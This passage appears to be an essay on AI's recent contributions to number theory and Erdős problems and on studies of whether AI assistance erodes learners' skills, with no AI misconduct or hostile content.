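The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem gives every θ below 1/2, so M_k has to exceed 4. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture would give every θ below 1 and lower the threshold to 2. Maynard showed that k = 5 is then enough, and the tuple {0, 2, 6, 8, 12} gives the conditional bound of 12.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, written with the company's AI model Claude. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the result with computer checks done outside the company, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis concerns how evenly primes spread among remainders, but it does not lower the threshold. It limits the error for each modulus to roughly √x. Adding up the errors for all moduli up to x^θ gives roughly x^(θ + 1/2), which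 is smaller than x only if θ is below 1/2. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already gives the same range on average over the moduli, which is all the sieve needs. Researchers can use a rough estimate like this to judge whether a powerful theorem is worth trying on a problem, and beginners pick up the habit by finding that many such theorems are not worth trying.

### How Polymath8b reached 246

*Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014) improves Maynard's method in two ways, with a larger region for F and a faster optimisation. Neither improvement uses anything stronger than the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem.

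The enlargement depends on a piece of school algebra, which OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes* sets out clearly. Write A for the sum inside the squared weight and B for a similar sum with smaller divisors. Then

A² = 2AB − B² + (A − B)².

The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound for A². Suppose the products of divisors go up to x^(1/4 + ε) in A and x^(1/4 − ε) in B, for some small ε. The moduli in A² would go up to x^(1/2 + 2ε), which is too large for the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, but those in AB stop at x^(1/2). The participants could therefore use a slightly larger region for F, although dropping the term weakened the bound. The full A² still appears in the part of S that does not involve primes, but that part only requires counting whole numbers, which is easy for much larger moduli.

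In the Polymath retrospective, Tao describes how the group found this trick while trying to improve the conditional bound of 12. They needed a ratio above 2 for k = 4, and over several weeks they raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951. They had already proved that Maynard's sieve could not raise the ratio above 2 without modification. When they "stumbled upon" the enlarged region, the ratio rose to 2.018, which gave a bound of 8 assuming the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. Proving a limit on one's own method is an important research skill, because it shows when to stop refining the method and change it. Exercises rarely require this, since whoever sets them has usually made sure that the intended method works.

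The numerical work turned the search for F into linear algebra. One chooses a finite list of polynomials and looks for the combination F = c₁G₁ + … + c_rG_r that makes the ratio largest. The numerator and denominator are then quadratic expressions in the coefficients, with matrices whose entries are integrals, and the best coefficients form an eigenvector. One rounds the computed coefficients to fractions and checks by exact arithmetic that the ratio exceeds the threshold. If it does, F can be used in the proof even if another combination would give a larger ratio.

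According to Tao, running a faster version of Maynard's code on more powerful computers lowered the bound from 600 to 300, and other refinements then lowered it to 246. This kind of work is good training in turning numerical evidence into a rigorous statement. It also shows students what their first-year courses are for. David Roberts, then a postdoctoral researcher in Adelaide, showed his algebra class comments from Tao's blog, some posted that day, to explain how researchers were using eigenvectors.

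### Stadlmann's combination of two methods

Zhang and the first Polymath8 project had proved estimates for moduli beyond x^(1/2), but only for smooth moduli, whose prime factors are all below x^δ for some small δ. Smoothness helps because the proofs split the modulus into factors of suitable sizes. For example, 30,030 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 has a divisor near almost any target size, while 30,026 = 2 × 15,013 has no divisor between 2 and 15,013.

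Restricting the sieve to smooth moduli also shrinks the region for F. For runs of three or more primes, Polymath8b gained more from the larger moduli than it lost from the smaller region, but for pairs of primes the loss was greater. Tao recalls that the group had difficulty combining the two kinds of estimate for pairs and turned to other improvements.

Stadlmann found a way to combine them. In her general plan, the divisors are unrestricted as long as the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers the resulting moduli. Beyond that point she limits the total size of the large divisors, so that every modulus has a large smooth factor even if it is not smooth itself. To prove the bound of 240, she used a simpler region with one set of limits throughout. When each divisor is written as a power of x, the exponents add up to less than 0.2605. The exponents above 0.028 add up to at most 0.15 if there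 are one or two of them, and to at most 0.17 if there are more. The moduli then reach x^0.506, only slightly past the old limit.

The published estimates did not apply to these moduli, some of which had prime factors that were much too large. Stadlmann reread the proofs, including those in her own earlier paper, and worked out which factorisations each step used. In several places she replaced one bound on exponential sums with a simpler and potentially weaker one that required less of the modulus. This is practice in checking what a proof uses instead of relying on the theorem's statement. Textbooks offer little of this practice because their authors have usually tidied the theorem and proof to match.

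She also had to integrate polynomials in 49 variables exactly, since even small errors in the matrices could give a false result. Mathematica, a standard program for this, could take ten minutes or more with only ten variables. She showed that the integrals over simple pieces of the region are polynomials in δ, and that their coefficients can be computed recursively from cases with fewer variables. The calculation then reduces to multiplying matrices. She had chosen the region partly to make this possible, so at every stage she was weighing what she could prove against what she could compute.

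In the first Polymath8 project, five groups divided up tasks like these. Stadlmann did all of them herself, so her two years of work probably gave her fuller training than most Polymath8 participants received.

### What Axiom and OpenAI did differently

Charton and colleagues at Axiom lowered k from 49 to 45 by using Stadlmann's method less wastefully. She had chosen limits simple enough to check by hand. The Axiom team let the limit on the large divisors rise in small steps, from 0.1554 for one divisor to 0.2162 for ten or more, and checked the required factorisations by computer in 455 cases. They then searched an 846-dimensional space of functions and found one with a ratio of about 4.0044, just above the threshold of 4.

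They also read her preprint critically. One of its printed conditions cannot hold for moduli just under x^(1/2), because it requires a sum of non-negative numbers to stay below a slightly negative limit. Charton and colleagues avoided this problem by treating those moduli separately. In their own paper, marked as a preliminary draft, a few parameter values disagree with the main table and look like remnants of an earlier search. Finding and fixing such problems is a large part of learning to do research, and both papers would make good material for a graduate seminar.

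OpenAI's proof, for k = 40, has more new structure. It relies on dense divisibility, which is weaker than smoothness and requires a number to have divisors close to every target size. Each modulus combines two products of divisors, one from each of the sums that the sieve multiplies together. OpenAI's conditions use the fact that small primes in one product can make up for a large prime in the other. A large prime p is acceptable if the smaller prime factors of the combined modulus multiply to at least p³/Y, where Y is the allowed gap between a target and the nearest divisor. The proof divides the factor p³ between the two products, in proportions that can vary with p. It also recovers part of the square that Polymath8b had dropped. The final inequality requires a quantity to exceed 1, which it does by at least 0.00002.

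The table shows how each proof reached a smaller k. The third column gives the largest moduli for which the proof must control the distribution of primes, or of a close substitute.

| Proof | k | Largest moduli | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard | 105 | below x^0.5 | 600 |
| Polymath | 50 | below x^0.5 | 246 |
| Stadlmann | 49 | x^0.506 | 240 |
| Charton and colleagues | 45 | x^0.514 | 212 |
| OpenAI | 40 | x^0.5253 | 186 |

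The bound of 182 comes from k = 39. *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Romyar Sharifi, 2026) explains the method for a function with 726 coefficients. On a region that is easy to integrate over, the function exceeds the threshold by about 0.00028. Restoring the conditions on the moduli reduces this margin by at most 0.00021, which leaves at least about 0.00007, so the proof succeeds.

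OpenAI's paper uses dense divisibility to enlarge the region, an idea that Polymath8b proposed in 2014 while warning that the integrals would be hard to evaluate for k around 50. This was close to an ideal apprenticeship problem for a doctoral student because it had a stated method, a known obstacle and a measurable goal. But nobody seems to have used the idea to lower the bound in the following twelve years, so it is uncertain whether AI took the problem from anyone.

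The paper also relies on Stadlmann's 2025 work on longer runs of primes. It adapts one of her estimates and uses her substitute for the primes, a function that is easier to control for large moduli and loses at most 2 in every 100,000 primes. Its introduction mentions her preprint on 240 only as independent, concurrent work. Her 2025 paper had improved the records slightly, but it supplied tools for each of the company proofs. People who work on incremental results can therefore produce useful methods as well as learn, and the new record is a poor guide to how useful those methods will be.

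A reader can learn the new factorisation argument from OpenAI's paper, where the central proof takes about half a page. But the paper credits the proof to GPT-6 Astra, so presumably no person had to try the failed ideas that came before it.

### What the participants in Polymath8 learned

The ten accounts in the Polymath retrospective are the best first-hand evidence of what people learned from this problem. Several participants started with something very small. Tao's first improvement was a quick calculation on the length of tuples, after which he tried to return to his other work. People needed only the first two pages of Zhang's paper to make the early gains, but to go further they had to read the next twenty or so, and eventually all of it. Few research problems are so easy to start and also give people a reason to learn more at each stage.

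Castryck joined for the programming challenge of finding narrow tuples, and gradually learned about the rest of Zhang's proof from the blog posts. He found this the most enriching part, calling it "a very stimulating way of learning and appreciating a new part of mathematics". But he also admitted that he had not grasped every detail, which made him uncomfortable as a co-author. The project gave him a reason to learn some number theory and people willing to explain it, though improving the number did not in itself teach him the subject.

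Pace Nielsen, an untenured assistant professor at Brigham Young University, began by pointing out minor corrections and asking questions, and became a full contributor after Maynard sent him some code. He realised that a construction the group was attempting would contradict the parity barrier, a known limit on what sieve methods can prove. Experts then turned his observation into formal mathematics. This is the clearest example in the retrospective of someone learning to judge which approaches can work, and he did it before the experts knew the answer.

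Participants also had to get used to being wrong in public. Maynard posted ideas he later considered "rather stupid", but he thought some of his half-finished ideas had helped more than polished ones would have a few days later. Sutherland wrote that becoming more comfortable with mistakes "can be a very positive thing". Even an expert could learn from the first project's paper how hard it is to get a long argument completely right. Emmanuel Kowalski, a professor at ETH Zurich, checked it line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake, but the referees then found several more.

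Two accounts weaken the claim that newcomers must obtain new results to learn. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate at the University of Memphis, contributed nothing to the project, but he and his classmates held a weekly seminar on the background theory. By the end he could explain the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem and the prime tuples conjecture, although most of the proof was still beyond him. Roberts, who works in a different field, also learned by reading along. Both depended on experts who explained their reasoning in public while they worked, and a company that releases only a finished proof does not provide that. Gibson and Roberts gained an overview of the subject and saw how research happens, but they did not get practice in doing it.

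By this time, a mathematician could also learn from this work without getting much credit for it. Nielsen decided at the outset that his work might not count towards tenure. Maynard, who did not yet have a permanent position, knew that hiring committees might give him little credit for joining a large collaboration, and advised other junior mathematicians to bear this in mind. They took part anyway because they found the problem interesting and wanted to understand it.

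These accounts probably make the experience look better than it was for the average participant. The contributors were looking back on a successful project with an unusually good leader, and people who gave up early had little reason to write. All the junior contributors to the mathematics already had doctorates or were close to finishing them, so the accounts are of little use for understanding how someone learns to do research for the first time. The participants also cannot know how much they would have learned by spending the same months on textbooks and solved problems.

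## What evidence is there that people lose skills when machines do the practice work?

The participants in Polymath8 remembered learning a great deal, but nobody tested their skills before and after. Researchers in other fields have tested how the skills of school pupils, programmers and doctors change when a machine takes over part of their work. The results bear on the premise that newcomers learn by doing modest work themselves. Hardly any of this research concerns mathematicians, so its relevance here depends largely on how far it applies to them.

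### Learning at the edge of skilled work

Jean Lave, an anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger gave the best-known account of apprenticeship in their 1991 book *Situated Learning*, in which newcomers start with real but minor tasks at the edge of a skilled group's work and take on harder ones as they improve. Apprentice tailors in Liberia began by sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, and learned to cut cloth much later. A badly sewn button is easy to fix, and apprentices learn how a garment fits together by finishing it. By contrast, Lave and Wenger described apprentice butchers in an American supermarket whose small tasks taught them little about cutting meat, because they spent their days wrapping it out of sight of the people who cut it.

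Small research tasks can work like the tailors' buttons. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly in the United States. One respondent got a first paper because an older student needed someone to do "simple but tedious" computations that extended an earlier result. The respondent learned a lot and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate, but thinks AI could now do the task easily.

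Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied what happens when experts no longer need a newcomer's help. In open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees take part from the start and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do most of the operation alone. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years comparing the two kinds of surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. He writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) that he watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours.

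The approved training worked well for open surgery but badly for robotic surgery, where trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told UC Santa Barbara. A small minority became skilled anyway. They specialised in robotics, neglecting everything else, spent their spare time on simulators and YouTube videos, or operated with little supervision on cases at the edge of their ability. Beane called these practices shadow learning because they went against the profession's norms.

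This fieldwork had no control group or test of surgical skill, and Beane relied on senior surgeons to say which trainees were performing well. It is still the closest parallel to the worry about apprenticeship problems. The trainees lost practice because the robot removed the surgeons' reason for involving them, not because they became lazy or handed their own work to a machine. Similarly, a supervisor who can get a lemma from a model in an hour has less reason to give it to a student. The exceptions suggest that the most determined mathematics students would probably still find a way to learn, so a department could go on producing a few excellent mathematicians while most of its students learned less.

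### Experiments on students and programmers

The best-known experiment on school mathematics took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which was similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used guidance from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

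In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found that students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. They had used the model as a "crutch". The hint-giving version removed this harm, but students who used it solved 127% more practice problems than the control group and still got about the same exam results, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. In both AI groups, practice scores greatly overstated what students had learned.

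Programmers learning on the job are in some ways closer to young researchers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

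The group with AI scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by six patterns of use.

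| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
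| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able. The randomised comparison is sounder, but it covers only about an hour of learning. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the trial to illustrate the difference between deskilling, when an expert stops practising and gets worse, and never-skilling, when a novice never becomes good. The fear is that young mathematicians will never become good. A quiz taken minutes after the task cannot show whether that happens, and the participants were not really novices. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more.

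Broader reviews show that the harm is far from universal. In a Stanford review of November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education gave strong causal evidence. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

One of the studies on producing work used records from an online mathematics platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they did worse on the kind of problem they could have pasted. The researchers inferred ChatGPT use from this pattern and did not observe it directly. But the students were doing ordinary coursework, and the result fits what happened in the Turkish classrooms.

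Other students learned more with AI than without it. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. Within the AI group, students who asked for explanations did better than those who used AI to draft text, though again the students had chosen how to use it.

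Most of the papers in the Stanford collection are preprints, and the language model that did the first round of screening may have missed some good studies. None of the evidence shows whether gains last beyond short periods, which matters more for mathematics because a doctorate takes years.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. One measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

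In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study, summarised in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This drop of 6 percentage points is large, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

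A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The detection rate barely changed for the six doctors who had done more than 1,000 examinations before the trial. The other seven, who had done between 100 and 1,000, found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these seven doctors' rates before and after AI were almost the same.

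The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their performance without it in others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. An earlier experiment had found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking it, and a habit of looking less carefully could fade once the AI is gone. If so, we can learn little about beginners from the Polish result, because they have no earlier skill to recover.

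The less experienced Norwegians are more relevant to apprenticeship, but their results are harder to interpret. They did better with AI but kept no clear part of the gain, so they learned little from it. Their examinations in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Some improvement over that time would be natural, but the trial had no comparison group that trained without AI. Other research cited by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that detection stops improving after about 300 examinations, so some of the doctors may have had little left to learn. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which is too few to detect a small change in any one person. All seven had also learned the basics before they used AI.

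### Chess and Go players

Board games offer the most hopeful comparison, because people have kept improving even though machines have been stronger than them for years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues later used another superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). Scientific American reports that the quality of the players' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in the game.

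Shin and colleagues write only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. Their caution is justified because the study compares time periods, so other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed. An AI also graded the moves, so a player who memorised the openings it rates highest would score higher even without understanding why they work. The rise in new moves is only weak evidence against pure copying, because a move can be new in human play and still come from a machine.

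Similar evidence comes from chess, where Gaessler and Piezunka studied the effect of training with early chess computers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports their finding that this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Weaker players gained most, and players at world-champion level did not improve. This gives some support to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's argument that chess engines widened access to high-level preparation and so produced the most globally diverse generation of top players. Buckmaster offers no figures, but a strong computer plausibly helps most when a player has no strong human partner nearby.

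In mathematics, too, one respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues reads papers much faster because AI answers most questions that would otherwise wait for a meeting with a supervisor. Students in small departments could gain even more because they have fewer experts to ask.

But chess and Go tournaments ban computer help, so a player who lets the engine do the thinking in training will lose, whereas a mathematician can put their name to a proof that a model found. Beginners can also still play a fresh game however strong the engines are, while an open problem can be solved for the first time only once. Buckmaster himself points out that chess survives partly because people enjoy watching other people play, and he does not expect an audience for mathematicians proving theorems. The games are therefore good evidence that people can learn from a stronger machine, but weak evidence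 that they will if nothing requires them to work without it.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that answers harm learning and hints help it. The Turkish experiment fits this, and so does a group of 2026 trials with 1,222 participants that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes. In those trials, people got better immediate results with AI help but did worse later on their own, and the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions.

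An experiment by Cao and colleagues, as reported by Walker and colleagues, found the opposite. GPT-5 gave 199 American college students feedback on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement and hints first. The students who saw the answer immediately did better on the later test. The results may differ because these students received the answers as feedback on their own work and so had something to compare them with, whereas the Turkish students could ask for an answer before they had tried anything. Teachers have long used full solutions as feedback, and few people think an answer key harms a student who has attempted the exercise.

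What the learner does therefore seems to matter more than what the machine reveals. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They gave 124 adults logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone before and after a middle phase, in which some participants could pay a small part of their reward to see where one object belonged.

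Seventy-five people never asked for help, including 42 who had no way to. They nearly doubled their speed, from about 2 correct objects a minute to 3.9, while people who asked for help ended at 3.4. Wu and colleagues then examined whether improvement was related to how often people asked or to how long they worked alone before asking. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more, and once the analysis accounted for that share, the number of requests made no clear difference.

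The randomized part of the experiment produced weaker results. Wu and colleagues assigned people to cheap help, expensive help or no help, and those with cheap help improved least. But the difference between them and the group with no help passed only a lenient statistical test. The difference was also in speed, since all three groups were about equally accurate at the end. People chose how long to work alone, so perhaps those who enjoyed the puzzles both persisted and improved.

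Yao's study of competitive programmers covers years instead of minutes, and its subjects are closer to research mathematicians in ability. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record whether people use AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, those who showed stronger signs after the release of ChatGPT improved slightly less. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain.

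Yao found no clear loss among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with somewhat better team scores. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds filtered out people who had used AI to avoid practising and left those who had used it to practise better. That is plausible, but the measure treats solving more problems at the first attempt as a sign of AI use. Programmers who are simply improving also do this, so some of the apparent AI use among the best contestants may just be skill.

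The effect may also depend on experience. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. AI improved the drafts that lawyers wrote with it. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly. The researchers concluded that AI had helped some juniors learn faster and had replaced learning for others.

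The experiments support the claim that people learn less when they let a machine do the reasoning they are supposed to be practising, and that their results with the machine make them look more skilled than they are. There is less evidence for the popular advice that AI is harmless if you ask it for explanations, because in most of these studies participants chose whether to ask for them.

### Doctoral students and research mathematicians

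No published study seems to have measured how AI affects the skills of doctoral students or research mathematicians. The only evidence is surveys and accounts by students and their mentors, which are useful mainly for showing what a proper study should test.

Brandenberger and colleagues ran a survey from 17 September to 8 October 2026, and about 85% of the respondents were graduate students. They asked respondents whether AI had already affected their growth as mathematicians, but did not test them. They call the survey an informal temperature check, since it spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth. The people with the strongest feelings were probably the most likely to reply.

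In their written answers, some respondents describe the kind of loss that the experiments measured. One sometimes has AI digest a difficult argument instead of working through it, and finds that "it gets harder next time". Another gets stuck less often because AI supplies a constant stream of ideas, but has missed obvious observations that it didn't suggest: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". A third has stopped proving technical lemmas to concentrate on concepts, but does not know whether that is good. Others report clear benefits, including faster literature searches, fewer mistakes in their writing and more time for the larger structure of a project.

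AI could also make people less willing to practice. In the survey, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow in India, writes in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that papers written with substantial help from AI have given him far less happiness than problems he struggled with for months. The experiments could not detect this effect because their participants were either paid to take part or tested in class.

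*All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026) describes ten undergraduates who each worked on an open problem for nine weeks at a summer research programme in Duluth, Minnesota. Their mentors had expected them to overuse AI, but only a minority seemed to use it often. The worst effects the mentors saw were on judgement. Some students spent a lot of effort on unpromising conjectures that AI had suggested, and others gave up too soon because AI had rated a problem as difficult. A few succeeded despite a discouraging assessment from AI.

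Defant and colleagues also explain why the same tool can be safer for an expert, who may quickly find the gap in an AI proof, while a novice could spend a week checking technical details first. They regard being stuck as an important part of research because insight most often comes from straining against a difficult step. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, gives a student's view of the same process. Beginners get a problem from a mentor, then read, try things and fail until something works, and AI shortens this long middle stage the most.

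One survey respondent does not expect this to do lasting damage and compares AI to the calculator, which never stopped people who wanted to understand mathematics from taking the time to do so. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) rejects that comparison because a calculator takes over a narrow procedure, whereas generative AI can do the writing, reading and analysis that make up most of a doctoral student's training. The second view seems closer to the truth for mathematics, where a model can now produce the entire proof. But the respondent is right that a tool cannot make anyone stop thinking, and the best programmers in Yao's study seem to have kept practising.

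The other findings apply only partly to doctoral students. A student who has AI prove every lemma will probably become worse at proving lemmas than one who does not. However, the experiments used tasks that take minutes or hours and have known answers, and none measured skills such as choosing a problem or knowing when to abandon an approach. Doctoral students are also more motivated than the average volunteer and more likely to want to understand the work, which may protect them from losing skills. But many of them face pressure to publish quickly, which the volunteers did not.

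A larger gap is that nearly all the experiments concern learners who hand their own practice to a machine, while the argument about apprenticeship problems is mainly about someone else's machine solving the problem first. Only the surgeons Beane studied resemble that case.

The people who learned well in these experiments practised on problems that already had answers. The Turkish control group worked through textbook problems, and the puzzle solvers improved on puzzles with known solutions. These results show that learners need to do the work themselves, but not that the problems have to be open. To test that, researchers would have to give one group of doctoral students open problems and another group solved problems of similar difficulty, with the solutions withheld, and then compare how well the two groups did research a few years later.

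## Is AI leaving beginners without problems to solve?

Mathematicians cannot run out of open problems, because anyone can invent one. In a thread on 8 September, Tao (2026) gave the example of computing the 10^10^10th digit of π, which would teach nobody anything. He compared good problems to drinking water, which a country can lack even when it is surrounded by ocean. Beginners have even fewer good problems to choose from, because theirs must be unsolved, easy enough for someone with a year or two of training, and connected to methods they will need again. Supervisors can pick such problems because they know roughly how hard the questions in their field are.

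Later in the thread, Tao (2026) wrote that AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. Nobody can say which problems are beyond AI, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies do not publish their failures. This makes it harder for supervisors to choose problems for students. They can easily try a model on a problem first, but if the model solves it, the problem is no longer open, and if the model fails, the problem may well be too hard for the student too.

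### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, from small puzzles to deep conjectures. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected more than 1,200 of them on a website since 2023, and their range gives a fair picture of how hard a problem AI can solve. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though in some cases someone had only found an old proof. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. These totals do not separate AI's solutions from people's, and many of the solutions are older than the site.

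AI began to add new solutions at the turn of the year. Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left college before finishing, announced one on Christmas Day 2025, but another user soon pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. On 4 January they got a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody found an earlier one. Price would ask a chatbot for a proof, have a fresh chat check it, and repeat until the proof held up. Companies also ran their systems over large parts of the list. A team led by Google DeepMind solved four problems in January after going through 700, and another DeepMind team reported in May that its agent had solved 9 of 353 on its own, for a few hundred dollars each. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from company laboratories.

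AI has had less success with the harder problems on the list. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that Bloom had chosen from the 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Each model worked without human guidance, on a budget of $300 per problem, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Stronger models have appeared since. The test is also weak evidence about the other 584 open problems, where a supervisor is more likely to look for something a student could do.

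### From OpenAI's October release to the Riemann hypothesis

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which contains ten results on long-standing problems. On 6 October it released 722 papers covering 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

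Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release four days later and estimated very roughly that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. Boykey Sidley (2026), in the newspaper column *Crossed Wires*, puts the number of formally verified proofs at about 300, which matches the 42% figure only if that is a percentage of the 722 papers and not of the 372 problems.

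The model made progress on 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it and fully solved about 6%. It solved a far larger share in some fields. Xiaolei Wu, a mathematician who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found "almost all the major open problems in my field" in the group theory section. Henry Bradford worried most about the next generation. He doubted that bright young people would still have enough reason to spend years refining their craft.

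In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) complains that OpenAI's papers lack proper attribution, contain serious errors, promise code that is missing, and are "fiendishly hard to parse". She also writes that some ChatGPT users had already found some of the results and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published first. She argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, and that OpenAI both neglected this duty and stopped its own customers from fulfilling it. Those customers can still publish a better account, but they have lost the first claim to the results and much of their reason to write one.

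Huiberts also thinks experts would soon have found similar results even without a language model. If she is right, the release only hastened the loss of these problems for beginners. The timing matters less to the field than to a third-year doctoral student, for whom a few months can determine whether they have a thesis.

One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros still in question have real part 1/2. Lowering 7/8 step by step looked like a new source of incremental results, much like lowering a prime gap bound. But 45 days later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge's work with Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.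 Alpöge's own part still mattered, as he has described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The amount of human help has varied a good deal over the year, and it does not follow the difficulty of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Problems | Outcome | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
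| 4 January | Erdős Problem 728 | Solution | Two friends prompted the model and arranged the checking |
| May | 353 Erdős problems | 9 solutions | Nothing during the search |
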